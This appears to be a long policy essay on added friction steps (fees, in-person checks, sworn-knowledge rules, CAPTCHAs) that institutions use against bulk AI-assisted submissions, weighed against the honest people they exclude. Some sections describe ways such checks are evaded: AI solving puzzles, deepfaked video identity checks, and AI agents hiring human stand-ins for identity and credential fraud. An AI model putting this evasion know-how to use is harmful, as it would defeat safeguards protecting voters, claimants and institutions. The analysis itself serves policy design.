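Chris Ramsey, a teacher whose cancer treatment had weakened his immune system, drove to a crowded hearing in Atlanta, paid $20 for parking and waited nearly two hours to defend his voter registration, which had a clerical error in the address. Joseph Riggs, who was living in a tent and used a post office box, feared that attending a hearing would cost him a taxi fare and a shift's pay. The county removed him from the voter rolls, and he didn't vote in 2022.

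The matching software makes these mistakes because it lacks full birth dates, driving licence numbers and Social Security numbers. When the elections director of Cherokee County tested ELLY, Richards' successor to EagleAI, it suggested that her spouse had voted twice and that a board member's living wife might be dead (Groves, 2026, *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms*). Richards acknowledges false positives and says officials have to decide what to do with the results.

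Officials who match records make similar mistakes. In October 2026 the ACLU of Georgia (2026), a civil liberties group, reviewed 7,642 Fulton County voters marked "challenged". The county had marked over 7,000 of them because its data listed their homes as nonresidential. The group checked 1,100 addresses at random and found that hundreds were houses, apartments or mixed-use buildings. The county replied that the mistakes would not stop any eligible resident from voting.

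### Sworn personal knowledge

Nevada requires anyone who challenges a voter to swear to personal knowledge of the facts. In *Updated Memo 2024-026*, Mark Wlaschin (2024), the state's deputy secretary for elections, defines personal knowledge as "firsthand knowledge through experience or observation" and tells county clerks to reject challenges that rest on a database. Such challenges predate AI, and Nevada's legislature tightened the rule in 1991, after people began challenging voters by comparing the rolls with driving licence addresses, and again in 2007.

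Requiring firsthand knowledge in effect limits how many submissions one person can make. A person might know firsthand that ten neighbours have moved away, but not that 10,000 strangers have, and software cannot supply that knowledge.

Even so, the rule didn't prevent a flood in 2024. The Pigpen Project, run by the activist Chuck Muth, challenged more than 30,000 Nevadans using change-of-address data (about 38,000, according to the ACLU's *Citizen Outreach Foundation v. Portillo*). The rule did give clerks a reason to reject the challenges without investigating each voter. According to The Nevada Independent's *How mass challenges to Nevada voter registrations face uphill legal battle*, clerks never considered most of them. In *Open Letter to Nevada Secretary of State*, Muth (2024) complained that the state had sent its guidance to clerks without telling him, a month after he openly submitted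 almost 4,000 challenges. He sued to make the counties act but, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, dropped the cases after what he called "nitpicking" objections, including one about whether his challenges needed a notary. Lawyers for the counties had also asked how he got the postal data, whose licence doesn't allow this use.

So the saving came from how easily clerks could reject bad challenges. A court certificate doesn't help in the same way, because a judge can't tell from a signature whether the citations are real. But a clerk who receives 4,000 affidavits from one person can be nearly certain that the person doesn't know 4,000 voters' circumstances.

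A strict firsthand-knowledge rule would also exclude good evidence. In June 2024 the election board in Forsyth County, Georgia, rejected 742 challenges based on EagleAI but upheld 45 that came with more detail, such as screenshots of government websites (Niesse, 2024, *More voter eligibility challenges expected under new Georgia law*). Nobody had observed those 45 voters firsthand, so Nevada's clerks would probably have rejected those challenges too. Requiring separate evidence for each voter would allow such challenges while making the thousandth as much work as the first.

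### Charging the challenger

Cobb County, near Atlanta, decided in 2024 to charge challengers for printing and posting notices to the voters they challenge. ABC News' *Big Georgia county to start charging some costs* reports that one batch of 2,472 notices cost about $1,600, or 65 cents each. At that price, Schneider's 31,500 challenges would have cost him about $20,000, while someone reporting a dead relative would pay less than a dollar.

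The usual objection to fees is weak here, because a challenger isn't claiming money to live on or defending a right of his own, and the fee shifts a cost from the county to the person who caused it. But a well-funded group could pay the fee. A cap on submissions would work better, because so few people file most of the challenges. With a limit of ten a year each, the six activists ProPublica reported on could have filed at most 60 a year between them, but Georgia's law rules out a limit.

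By contrast, the Georgia State Election Board (2026) proposed a rule for its June 2026 meeting under which a challenger would supply one copy of the evidence and the county would make any others. The Campaign Legal Center objected that the rule would stop counties from recovering their costs.

Requiring people to appear in person can also shift the burden, depending on who has to attend. In October 2024, more than 100 voters came to a hearing in Bryan County on 859 voter challenges, and the board dismissed all the challenges because the challenger did not attend. If the county had heard the challenger before writing to any voters, the voters could have stayed at home.

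### Kansas and proof of citizenship

Rules that require documents from voters burden everyone who registers or votes. Their supporters wanted to prevent noncitizens from voting, or people from voting under another name, rather than to defend against AI, and most of the rules are older than ChatGPT. Even so, they provide the best evidence of what happens when millions of people have to complete identity checks.

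In 2013, Kansas began requiring new voters to show documents proving citizenship, such as a birth certificate or passport. It cancelled the applications of people who didn't do so within 90 days. According to Midpage's summary of *Fish v. Schwab*, the court case over the rule, the trial court found that Kansas had suspended or cancelled about 31,089 applications, roughly 12% of new registrations between 2013 and 2015. The court also found that officials had identified about 39 noncitizens on the rolls over about 19 years.

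That is about 800 blocked applications for each noncitizen found, and the blocked applications came from a much shorter period. The ratio is inexact because some of the blocked applicants may have been noncitizens and officials won't have found every noncitizen who registered. But officials would have to have missed hundreds of noncitizens for each one they found to bring the two numbers close. In August 2026 President Trump claimed that a Census Bureau analysis proved that over 24,000 noncitizens had voted in 2020. Wang, Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) report in *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* that experts dispute the analysis. Even if the figure were right, it would be about one in 5,300 of the 128 million voter records the bureau analysed.

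A federal appeals court struck down the Kansas rule in 2020. Judge Jerome Holmes wrote that the state's interests "do not justify the burden imposed on the right to vote", as The Washington Times (2020) reported.

### Why strict identification laws didn't lower turnout

Some states require voters to show identification at the polls. Under strict versions of these laws, a voter without it has to take a further step afterwards before the vote counts. *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (2021), by the economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, used 1.6 billion records from 2008 to 2018 to compare turnout in states that adopted strict laws with turnout elsewhere, before and after the change. It found no negative effect on registration or turnout, overall or for any group by race, sex, age or party. Extra voters brought out by campaigns against the laws didn't seem to explain this result.

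Their result and the Kansas figures can both be true because the two rules require different documents at different times. Most people carry a driving licence when they go to vote, but few carry a birth certificate when they register at a licensing office. A voter without identification at the polls can also fix the problem within days, whereas an applicant in Kansas whose registration lapsed had to start again.

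Kansas had about 1.8 million registered voters, so the 31,089 blocked applicants equalled less than 2% of that number. Some of them later registered successfully, and others would not have voted anyway. If half would have voted, turnout among registered voters fell by about one percentage point. A drop that small is hard to detect because turnout varies much more between states and elections. A rule can therefore block thousands of people and barely change average turnout.

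Cantoni and Pons also found no effect of identity checks on fraud. That makes sense if having to vote in person already made impersonating another voter too much trouble, because the checks would then have added little protection.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

Most US federal agencies must let the public comment on a proposed rule before they adopt it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. One 19-year-old student used software to submit, under invented names, over 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality. Broadband companies funded a campaign that spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million comments opposing net neutrality.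 The campaign used marketing firms that put real people's names to comments without their consent.

A CAPTCHA would probably have been too expensive for the student but not for the industry campaign. At half a cent to two cents per solution, the student would have had to pay roughly $38,000 to $154,000. The campaign would have had to pay $42,000 to $170,000, at most 4% of what it spent. Checking names against a public register would have caught the student's invented names but not the campaign's, which belonged to real people. Asking each person to confirm the comment would have been better, provided that the agency contacted them at an address the sender hadn't supplied.

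Agencies could at least recognise many of those comments because they repeated the same text, a clue that AI removes. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health insurance proposal and submitted them to a federal website. His comments made up more than half of the total, and people in a test did no better than guessing when asked to tell them from human ones. Weiss then informed the agency and withdrew them.

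In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase down gas water heaters and furnaces. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-assisted advocacy. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that staff had contacted a small number of the supposed authors and that at least three denied writing anything. These denials show that some comments were false, but not how many, or whether the comments decided the vote.

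A larger random check could estimate the share of false comments. Contacting a few hundred of the named commenters costs about the same whether an agency has 20,000 comments or 20 million, and 200 answers would give the share to within about seven percentage points. The estimate would be less reliable if people who had written nothing ignored the message.

### Blocking and batching

Schmitz and colleagues record two other responses. In one, authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses during a consultation on Japan's national energy plan. Blocking addresses costs an agency almost nothing, but a bulk sender can switch to a new one, and the block may also shut out office employees or university students who share the old one.

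Authorities in Japan also dismissed comments in batches, as did German authorities consulting the public on environmental impact assessments. An official groups the comments that make the same point and answers the point once. Schmitz and colleagues think these responses appear to have worked. Unlike blocking, batching lets everyone comment without proving who they are. But an unusual comment may end up in the wrong group, for instance when a resident mentions a well on the affected land but otherwise uses much the same wording as a campaign.

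### Whether the number should count

Batching makes sense only if an agency cares about what the comments argue and not how many people sent them. US law mostly works this way. An agency must respond to significant points, but a million copies of the same objection count as one. By that standard, the 18 million fake comments should have made little work for the FCC beyond sorting. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies consider software that groups identical comments.

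Ignoring how many copies of a comment arrive takes away the reason for sending them. This does more than a puzzle or an identity check would, and it requires no extra work from honest commenters. It is weaker against a sender who uses AI to write 500 different technical objections, each with its own references. The agency can't group these as copies, and if an official needs two hours to examine each one, they take 1,000 hours. Asking commenters to put their main points and evidence on a short form would help officials discard the empty objections sooner, but an expert would still have to review a few.

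The number of objectors also matters to elected boards. The South Coast board had good reason to care how many households objected to replacing their heaters, because that affects whether people would comply. Comment counts are a poor measure of this, even when every comment is real, because people with strong views and organised groups write far more often than others. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would estimate the share who object to within about three percentage points, and a campaign can't add people to the sample.

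## Who is shut out by an added step

Every added step turns away some people whose submissions are sound. Economists have argued that this loss can be acceptable, and even useful, if the people who give up are mostly those who need the service least. The argument comes from research on welfare benefits, for which governments have long made applicants queue, travel and fill in forms.

### The theory of ordeals

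*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) uses the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that helps nobody else. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling in health care as examples. A fee is not an ordeal in this sense, because the institution receives the money.

Suppose a payment would raise one person's welfare by 100 units and another's by 10. If applying lowers each person's welfare by 11 units, the second person doesn't apply, while the first does and ends up 89 units better off. The government has sorted them without examining either, and it can spend the money it saves on people like the first.

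A step that is equally burdensome for everyone sorts people only if those who should get the payment value it more or have a better chance of receiving it. Otherwise the step must be harder on the undeserving. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions must "impose substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients". They give the example of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, which paid for some care only in hospital. Most seriously ill patients want to be in hospital anyway, so the rule is little burden to them, while people with minor complaints would rather stay at home. But the rule also kept a girl with viral encephalitis in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and care there would have cost less, until President Reagan had it waived for her.

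Waiting is the standard example of an ordeal that should favour the poor, because an hour is worth more to someone on a high wage. But a richer applicant may have a car, and a poorer one may lose a day's pay that the family needs for food. In an appendix to their study of disability benefits, Deshpande and Li show that the theory gives the opposite result if applying takes mental effort instead of time. A complicated form then deters the people who find forms hardest, who are often the ones the benefit is for.

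### Applying in person in Indonesia

The strongest evidence for ordeals comes from a cash programme for Indonesia's poorest families, which pays an average of $130 a year for six years. Officials normally visit households on an existing list, and others that village leaders suggest, and ask about 30 things that are easy to observe, such as the type of roof or whether the family owns a motorbike. They enrol the families whose answers predict that they are very poor.

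In *Self-Targeting* (2013), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned 400 villages either to this process or to one in which families had to come to a registration site and answer the same questions. The trip and the queue took about half a day and cost an average of $1.70 in money and lost time. Officials then checked most of the successful applicants at home and rejected about a third of those they checked.

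The programme reached poorer people in the application villages, where the families who received money consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages. The very poorest were also twice as likely to receive money there, partly because a family missing from the officials' list could now apply.

Even so, only about 60% of the very poorest applied. Their chance of qualifying was as high as 40% in some cases, which made an application worth about $300. Costs and benefits can't explain why so many of them didn't apply.

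The researchers also varied the size of the burden, moving the registration site further away in some villages and requiring both spouses to attend in others. Neither change improved the selection, and the greater distance put off rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. Their explanation is that better-off families expected to fail the asset test, so a small burden was enough to keep them away, and a larger one mostly deterred people who had reason to apply.

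### Closing Social Security offices

Staff in the local offices of the US Social Security Administration help people file claims for disability benefits, but other officials decide the claims. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing 118 of these offices. They compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

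After the closings, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The average applicant's chance of success therefore fell by about 7%, whereas it would have risen if the closings had mainly put off people with weak claims. The largest losses were among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low previous earnings.

The drive to the nearest open office grew by about 10 minutes, but this explained only 4% of the fall in applications. Crowding at the neighbouring offices explained 54%, although the average wait there rose by just 4.8 minutes and the time to process a claim by 3.4 days. Other difficulties of switching offices explained the rest. People who gave up behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour, far more than most of them had earned.

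Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. They use the government's standard of who is disabled enough to deserve help. If only the most severely disabled people deserve it, the closings did more good than harm.

### Help with food assistance

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) tested the effect of reducing the burden of applying for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The study identified about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified but had not enrolled. A third received a letter telling them they probably qualified. Another third received the letter and an offer of phone assistance from someone who would fill in the form and help gather the documents. The remaining third received nothing.

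After nine months, 6% of those left alone had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got the letter and 18% of those who were also offered help. The extra enrollees qualified for smaller benefits and were less ill than those who enrolled without prompting. This fits the theory, since the paperwork had been holding back less needy people.

About 70% of the people who got a letter never phoned, and they looked needier than those who did. The researchers' estimates also suggest that the neediest people most underestimate what they would gain from applying. If so, not applying is weak evidence that someone can do without the benefit.

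About 75% of applications succeeded in each of the three groups. Phone help tripled enrolment without increasing the share of applications that failed, perhaps because the helpers assessed each caller's likely eligibility before filling in the form.

### Why the results differ

The Indonesian step gave people a new way into the programme, while the office closings took help away from people already trying to get in. Applicants also differed in how well they could judge their chances. A family with a refrigerator and a motorbike can guess that it won't pass a poverty test, but someone with back pain and depression can't easily tell without advice whether they meet the legal definition of disability. When an office closed, such applicants lost a source of that advice as well as having to travel further.

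The studies also measure need differently. Deshpande and Li look at whether officials would have approved the claim, whereas Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compare the poverty and health of people, most of whom qualified. An added step can therefore keep out people with less need, including thousands who are entitled to help.

The Indonesian result depended on two conditions that are weaker in cases of automated flooding. Families judged their own chances fairly well, whereas a chatbot that encourages its user to sue can make a hopeless claim look promising. Officials also checked the families' answers, so better-off families expected to fail. Without those checks, the same half-day trip would have deterred far fewer of them.

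### Social Security's identity checks

In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people claiming benefits by phone would have to prove their identity online or at a local office, citing fraud rather than AI. Doris Diaz, a senior official, estimated in an internal memo that this would send 75,000 to 85,000 people to the offices each week (Fortune, 2025), or about four million visits a year. The offices had received nearly 32 million visitors the year before, according to *Trump Administration Plans to Force Millions More Seniors and People With Disabilities* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank. The centre calculated that some six million older people would face a 45-mile trip.

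The Social Security Administration relaxed its new identity-proofing requirements in stages. On 26 March 2025 it postponed their start to 14 April and exempted claims for disability benefits, Medicare and support for people on very low incomes (*Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements*, 2025). It could also excuse people in dire need, such as the terminally ill, but planned to require documents and a manager's approval. On 8 April it dropped most of the remaining requirements. Software would check every phone claim, and only people the software flagged would have to visit an office, according to KPBS's *Trump administration changes course on in-person requirements for Social Security* (2025).

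The replacement required staff to hold each phone claim for up to three business days while the software ran. Stephen Evangelista, the deputy commissioner for operations, recommended ending the hold in a memo of 9 May, released as the Social Security Administration's *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (2025). He wrote that it had cut offices' ability to process retirement claims on time by 25%, and that none of the flagged cases had shown a high probability of fraud. The check had been running for less than four weeks, and the number of detected cases doesn't measure how many fraudsters it deterred.

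In July the SSA proposed a similar requirement for four routine phone services, including a change of address. Callers would have had to give a code from their online account or visit an office, and the agency expected 3.4 million more visits a year. After protests it made the code optional, as AARP's *SSA Drops Proposed Restrictions on Some Phone Services* reports. The requirement still applies to people changing the bank account that receives their payments, a change from which a thief can profit directly. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimated that this rule would lead to 1.9 million extra trips a year.

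By December 2025 the agency was aiming for about 15 million fewer office visits, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices* (2025). Most of the March plan never took effect, so no one knows how many claimants it would have shut out. The office closings suggest that much of the harm would have come from crowding, which also affects visitors who don't need to prove their identity.

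### What people pay with

Different steps shut out different people, since someone short of money may have plenty of time. A fee is hardest on the poor. A wait or an interview is hardest on carers and on workers who lose pay for each hour away. A compulsory visit is hardest on disabled people and those who live far from an office. Document checks shut out people without valid papers, including some who have moved often or left home in a hurry.

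Steps that expose personal details can also shut people out. A tenant may decide not to object to their landlord's building plan if the council publishes objectors' names, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may avoid any procedure that puts their address on record.

Money can replace most of the other resources. Naito points out that well-off applicants can hire someone to wait for them. They can also take a taxi to the office or pay for a new passport. Free time can't easily be turned into money for a fee.

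| Added step | What people pay with | Who finds it hardest | Known number shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs on websites | Attention, or data about themselves | People with visual disabilities, people who protect their privacy | Unknown, though two testers failed about 6% of puzzles at the first attempt |
| Extra job interviews in person | Time and travel | Carers, people in work, applicants from other regions | Unknown |
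| Identity check for student aid | Documents and a phone with a camera | People without valid photo ID, homeless young people | Unknown |
| arXiv's cap and endorsement rule | Delayed papers, and contacts | Researchers who work alone, newcomers | Unknown |
| Certificates in US courts | Hours of checking, and the risk of a fine | Careful people without a lawyer | Unknown |
| Proposed fee in German social courts | Money | People on basic income support | Not in force, but British tribunal fees cut claims by 66% to 70% |
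| Proof of citizenship to vote in Kansas | Documents | People without a passport or birth certificate to hand | About 31,000 registrations blocked, some only for a time |
| Identity checks at Social Security offices | Presence | Older people who don't drive, rural claimants | Mostly withdrawn before it took effect |

The British and Kansas figures both come from court judgments. Institutions that add a step usually count the bad submissions it stops but have little reason to look for the honest people who gave up. In both cases, nobody closely examined how many people had given up until opponents sued.

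The missing numbers matter most for votes and benefits, because someone wrongly shut out of those can't turn to another provider.

### AI as an adviser

Many people who now use chatbots to write to public authorities did not write to them before. Schmitz and colleagues divide the burden of dealing with government into the effort of learning the rules, the work of complying with them and the emotional strain. AI can reduce all three by explaining rules in plain language, completing forms, tracking deadlines and sparing people from repeating a painful story to another official. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study that classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as seeking help with government.

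People with a lawyer or a well-informed relative already had help with writing, so automated tools mainly benefit those without it. An added step can take back that gain. Suppose a claimant once needed eight hours to write an objection to a benefit decision and now needs one. If the authority starts to require an appointment that takes half a day, the claimant loses more than half of the time saved. Someone whose lawyer can attend the appointment loses almost nothing.

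The step is worse for a claimant who doesn't use AI. The objection still takes that person eight hours and the appointment adds four, so applying is harder than it was before chatbots existed. In Pennsylvania the neediest people were the least likely to take up an offer of help, and they may also be the least likely to use chatbots. If so, they would be the most likely to face the full twelve hours.

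This is a strong argument against steps that burden everyone, but it doesn't show that making an application easier always helps. A chatbot that invents a court ruling or recommends the wrong procedure can waste its user's time and money. The phone helpers in Pennsylvania checked whether people qualified before they applied, which a chatbot may not do.

### Exclusion by delay

An institution that adds no step can still shut people out. If an office can examine 100 claims a week and receives 110, the backlog grows by ten a week. After a year the backlog is 520 claims, and a new claimant waits more than five weeks before anyone looks at the file. Someone with savings can wait, but a person who can't pay the rent may have to borrow or give up. Naito argues that an overloaded institution always rations access, either through stated rules or through longer queues and less careful work.

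Social Security claimants faced this in 2025, although AI was not the cause. The agency was cutting staff while it received a record number of retirement claims. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), fewer than half of callers eventually reached a representative, and most retirees and bereaved relatives waited more than 28 days for an appointment. The agency then moved 1,000 office staff to the phones, which may have shortened waits on the phone but lengthened them at its offices.

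Deshpande and Li found that crowding explained just over half of the 10% fall in applications, so longer queues put off about one applicant in twenty. Because no official rejected these people, they don't appear in any count of refusals.

Superficial review does a different kind of harm. Naito cites research finding that when patent examiners are promoted and get less time for each application, they search less and grant more and weaker patents. This favours applicants but harms competitors who have to fight or work around a bad patent. In a benefits office, a hurried official may refuse a sound claim because one document is missing.

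An added step improves access overall only if it shuts out fewer people than the delay it removes would have. Hardly any institution knows either number. The comparison also depends on how much staff time the step takes. A fee or a submission cap takes little and can shorten a queue, but an in-person identity check may need the same employees who would otherwise deal with claims. Social Security's three-day hold made honest claimants wait longer, with no measurable benefit to the agency.

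### Ways to lower the burden

The Indonesian experiment suggests that an added step should be small and followed by a proper check. Having to spend half a day applying was enough to discourage the better-off families, and a longer journey only reduced the number of applicants further.

Waivers help people the rule doesn't fit, and many people may need one. In the Indonesian villages where both spouses had to attend, 29% of applicants brought a letter from the head of the hamlet excusing the absent spouse. But applying for a waiver is also a burden. Social Security's planned exceptions required documents and a manager's approval, whereas a rule that exempts everyone already receiving a means-tested benefit requires nothing more of them. Naito suggests that staff who don't judge the submissions could grant waivers on formal grounds such as disability, distance or income, with a limited number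 per person so that a bulk sender couldn't use them to avoid the step altogether.

Institutions can also let people choose how to complete the step. Someone who can't travel might prove their identity on a video call, and someone without a camera might visit an office or send a registered representative. Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) describes staff who travel to remote communities, and a plan to let residents order replacement Social Security cards online. About 15,000 Alaskans need one each year, and many have to travel a long way to get it. But a bulk sender will choose whichever route is easiest, as programs can with the audio version of a CAPTCHA, so each alternative has to be about as hard for a bulk sender as the main step.

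The most promising way to spare ordinary people is to apply the step only above a normal number of submissions. Under Naito's proposal, identified submitters could send a few items per period without friction, and each further item would take some of their time. In Georgia, where six activists filed most of the voter challenges that ProPublica counted, such a threshold would have affected very few other people. Naito would also take length into account. This would burden some honest people with complicated cases, such as a disabled claimant with a thick medical file, so he proposes a maximum burden per submission and a credit for anyone whose case takes less work than its length suggested.

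A threshold doesn't stop a flood of people who each file once, so an institution may decide to require a step of everyone. It can then at least write to people who start and don't finish. In Pennsylvania, leaving out a reminder postcard made the letter about 20% less effective, and the letter and postcard cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled. Asking people who don't finish why they stopped would also begin to supply the numbers missing from most of these cases.

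## How long each kind of step resists better AI

An added step stops deterring bulk senders once a program can complete it for almost nothing, or once they can cheaply hire people to complete it. People must be paid each time, so a step that only people can complete still deters senders whose submissions are each worth less than that payment.

| Step, from least to most durable | Against a machine, late 2026 | Against a paid stand-in |
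|---|---|---|
| Effort in writing | Fails | The sender doesn't need one |
| Puzzle | Mostly fails | Fails for a cent or two |
| Length limit | Fails as a deterrent, though staff still read less | The sender doesn't need one |
| Live voice or video call | Unreliable | Fails for about an hour's pay |
| Identity document shown online | Unreliable | Fails if someone lends or sells an identity |
| Fee | Holds while it exceeds the value of the item | The sender doesn't need one |
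| Personal time at a supervised place | Holds | Fails for a wage, paid again for each item |
| Legal liability | Holds if the institution can find the signer | Partly holds, because the stand-in takes on the risk |
| Presence in person with a matching photo ID | Holds | Mostly holds |

The order is rough because the strength of fees, and of the steps listed below them, depends more on what a submission is worth than on what AI can do.

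### Writing, puzzles and length limits

The effort of writing was the first step to stop working as a barrier, as the tailored proposals on Freelancer.com showed. Puzzles lasted longer, but newer models can solve about half of the types that GPT-5 could not solve.

Patent offices have long experience with limits on things that staff can count, such as claims, the numbered statements in an application of what the patent would protect. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications in which extra claims lengthened the examination whatever its outcome. In 2008 the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to a 2025 working paper by Lefebre, Debackere and Willekens that Naito also cites. They reduced the depth of their claims, probably by dropping some of the narrower ones that build on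 a main claim.

The fee may still have helped examiners, who had fewer claims to read. In the United States, examiners' work seems to have shifted elsewhere. The US patent office charges for claims beyond twenty but very little for length, and the descriptive part of applications has grown longer for two decades. Patent lawyers also advise clients to merge several claims into one that lists alternatives. In 2007 the office tried to set a firmer limit of 25 claims, at most five of them independent, but withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

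Those applicants had to find and make such changes by hand. A chatbot can now shorten a text to fifteen pages without reducing what it covers, so a limit on any one feature is easier to get around.

Naito proposes combining several features, such as pages, claims and cited references, into one score. For each feature, the office divides the application's count by the median from a fixed earlier period. It raises any result below one to one, then multiplies the results. A higher score brings more friction. An application with twice the median number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims, but only a fifth of the median pages and references, scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. Without the floor of one, the second application would score only 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, because its low page and reference counts would offset its many claims.

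Nobody has tested whether this score predicts how long a review takes. Naito also accepts that applicants with AI tools may learn to get around it within a year or two.

### Video calls and documents on a screen

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, August 2024) reported that AI could give a caller someone else's face on a video chat, speak in a realistic voice and fool checks that match a selfie to a driving licence. Impostors had already posed convincingly as executives and politicians on video calls. The paper concluded that neither selfie checks nor live calls would withstand highly capable AI. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this assessment is more likely to understate the problem than to overstate it.

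The college and employer cases fit this. The San Diego applicant's login locations and the Markup candidate's remark about the weather raised doubts, but their faces on screen did not.

It is often unclear whether the face on a call is computer-generated or belongs to someone hired to appear. Software that detects generated video can't catch a hired person. Checking a document against the issuer's records costs more and catches some forgeries, but not a genuine document that its owner has lent.

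### Fees

A program with access to a payment card can pay a fee as easily as a person can, so a fee doesn't depend on telling programs from people. Better AI weakens the fee indirectly, by making each submission worth more. Naito argues that when the expected return exceeds the fee, the fee taxes volume but no longer limits it.

Japan may soon provide a test of whether fees can protect patent examiners. Its patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The office charges a separate fee of 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim when an applicant requests examination. If most of the new applicants never request it, the fee will have protected the examiners even though it didn't prevent the surge in filings.

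### People for hire

A program can't sit in a waiting room or hand papers to a clerk, but since February 2026 it has been able to hire someone to do so through the marketplace RentAHuman. People, or AI agents acting for them, advertise tasks there and pay whoever completes them. In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists the company's team size as three.

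The number of jobs is much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were public on 20 February, which had drawn 50,953 applications, a median of 29 each. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found that requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks advertised on 31 May. Just under half required physical action. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty.

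It is unclear how many of the employers are machines. In YeckehZaare's sample, 676 tasks were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Mehta and Deshkumar found that software had posted about a third of their listings, nearly all of them labelled "human", so the labels are a poor guide. But a person can also post through software, and the company's founder told El País that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

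| Task | Pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Median listing, February 2026 | $25 per worker | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Standing in for another person's identity (four listings) | $60 an hour (median) | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Account and credential fraud (eight listings) | $13 (median) | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Holding a sign in Budapest for two hours | $70 | Pérez Colomé |
| Walking in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes | €9 | Pérez Colomé |
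| Delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic | $110 | Futurism |

Only the Budapest and Porto figures come from jobs that someone is known to have done, according to *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026). The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", and a Hungarian artist had placed the order to try out the site. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reports that the flower delivery was publicity for an AI start-up, and the reporter who got the job didn't go through with it.

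Bulk senders could always hire people, so the marketplace mainly saves them the trouble of finding and instructing someone in each town. That makes in-person rules weaker, but not as weak as CAPTCHAs. Paying a stand-in $25 makes sense for a submission worth several hundred dollars, but not for one worth 50 cents or even five dollars.

In-person rules also differ in whether they require a particular person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions attending a meeting in person among the tasks on offer, and anyone could carry a document to a court clerk for $25. But a stand-in who has to show matching photo ID can use only his own identity, unless he risks arrest by carrying a forged ID. He can't collect student aid or vote in 50 names. An employer who interviews in person will notice if someone else arrives on the first day of work. Requiring only that someone attend therefore gives much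 less protection than requiring the applicant to attend, although it is just as hard on carers and people who live far away.

### Signatures

A program can produce a signed statement, but a court can't fine it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so when it hires someone, the contract might bind its developer, the account's owner or the platform. Institutions that rely on liability need an identified person to sign. Someone who signs for a stranger risks the penalty and should demand more than $25, unless he has no money to lose or doesn't understand the risk.

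Better AI could make liability stronger, because software can help look for invented citations. Fines in US federal courts have averaged only about $14 per AI-drafted case, by the rough estimate given earlier. A $5,000 fine in one of every ten such cases would raise the average to $500, more than the filing fee.

### Naito's four requirements

Naito describes what a step must do to keep limiting volume when AI can produce submissions at almost no cost. The step, which applies only to submissions beyond a person's normal allowance, must meet four requirements:

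- **No judging of content.** Software that judges content makes mistakes, and senders can learn to satisfy it. A human judge uses up the time that the step is supposed to protect.
- **No use of reviewers' time** that grows with the number of submissions.
- **Payment in a verified person's own time.** If senders could pay in money, a fee high enough to limit a rich one would exclude many others.
- **A separate cost for each item**, so that no single payment, certificate or credential clears a whole batch.

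| Step | No judging of content | No reviewers' time | A verified person's own time | Separate cost for each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Yes | Yes | No, anyone can solve it | Yes |
| Extra job interview | No | No | Yes, in person | Yes |
| IJCAI's $100 fee | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| STOC's author video | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the author is real | Yes |
| Court certificate | Yes | No, a judge must check the citations | No, signing takes seconds | Yes |
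| Nevada's sworn personal knowledge | Yes | Mostly | Yes, in gaining the knowledge | Yes |
| Filing on paper at the clerk's office | Yes | Yes | Only if the litigant goes himself | Yes |

The interview and the author video do worst on the first two requirements, but they are the only steps in the table that show anything about quality. A step that meets all four admits anyone willing to put in the time, and someone with a worthless idea may have more free time than someone with a good one. Nevada's rule comes close to meeting all four but didn't prevent a flood of challenges. It helped because clerks could reject the challenges on sight, a requirement Naito's list doesn't include.

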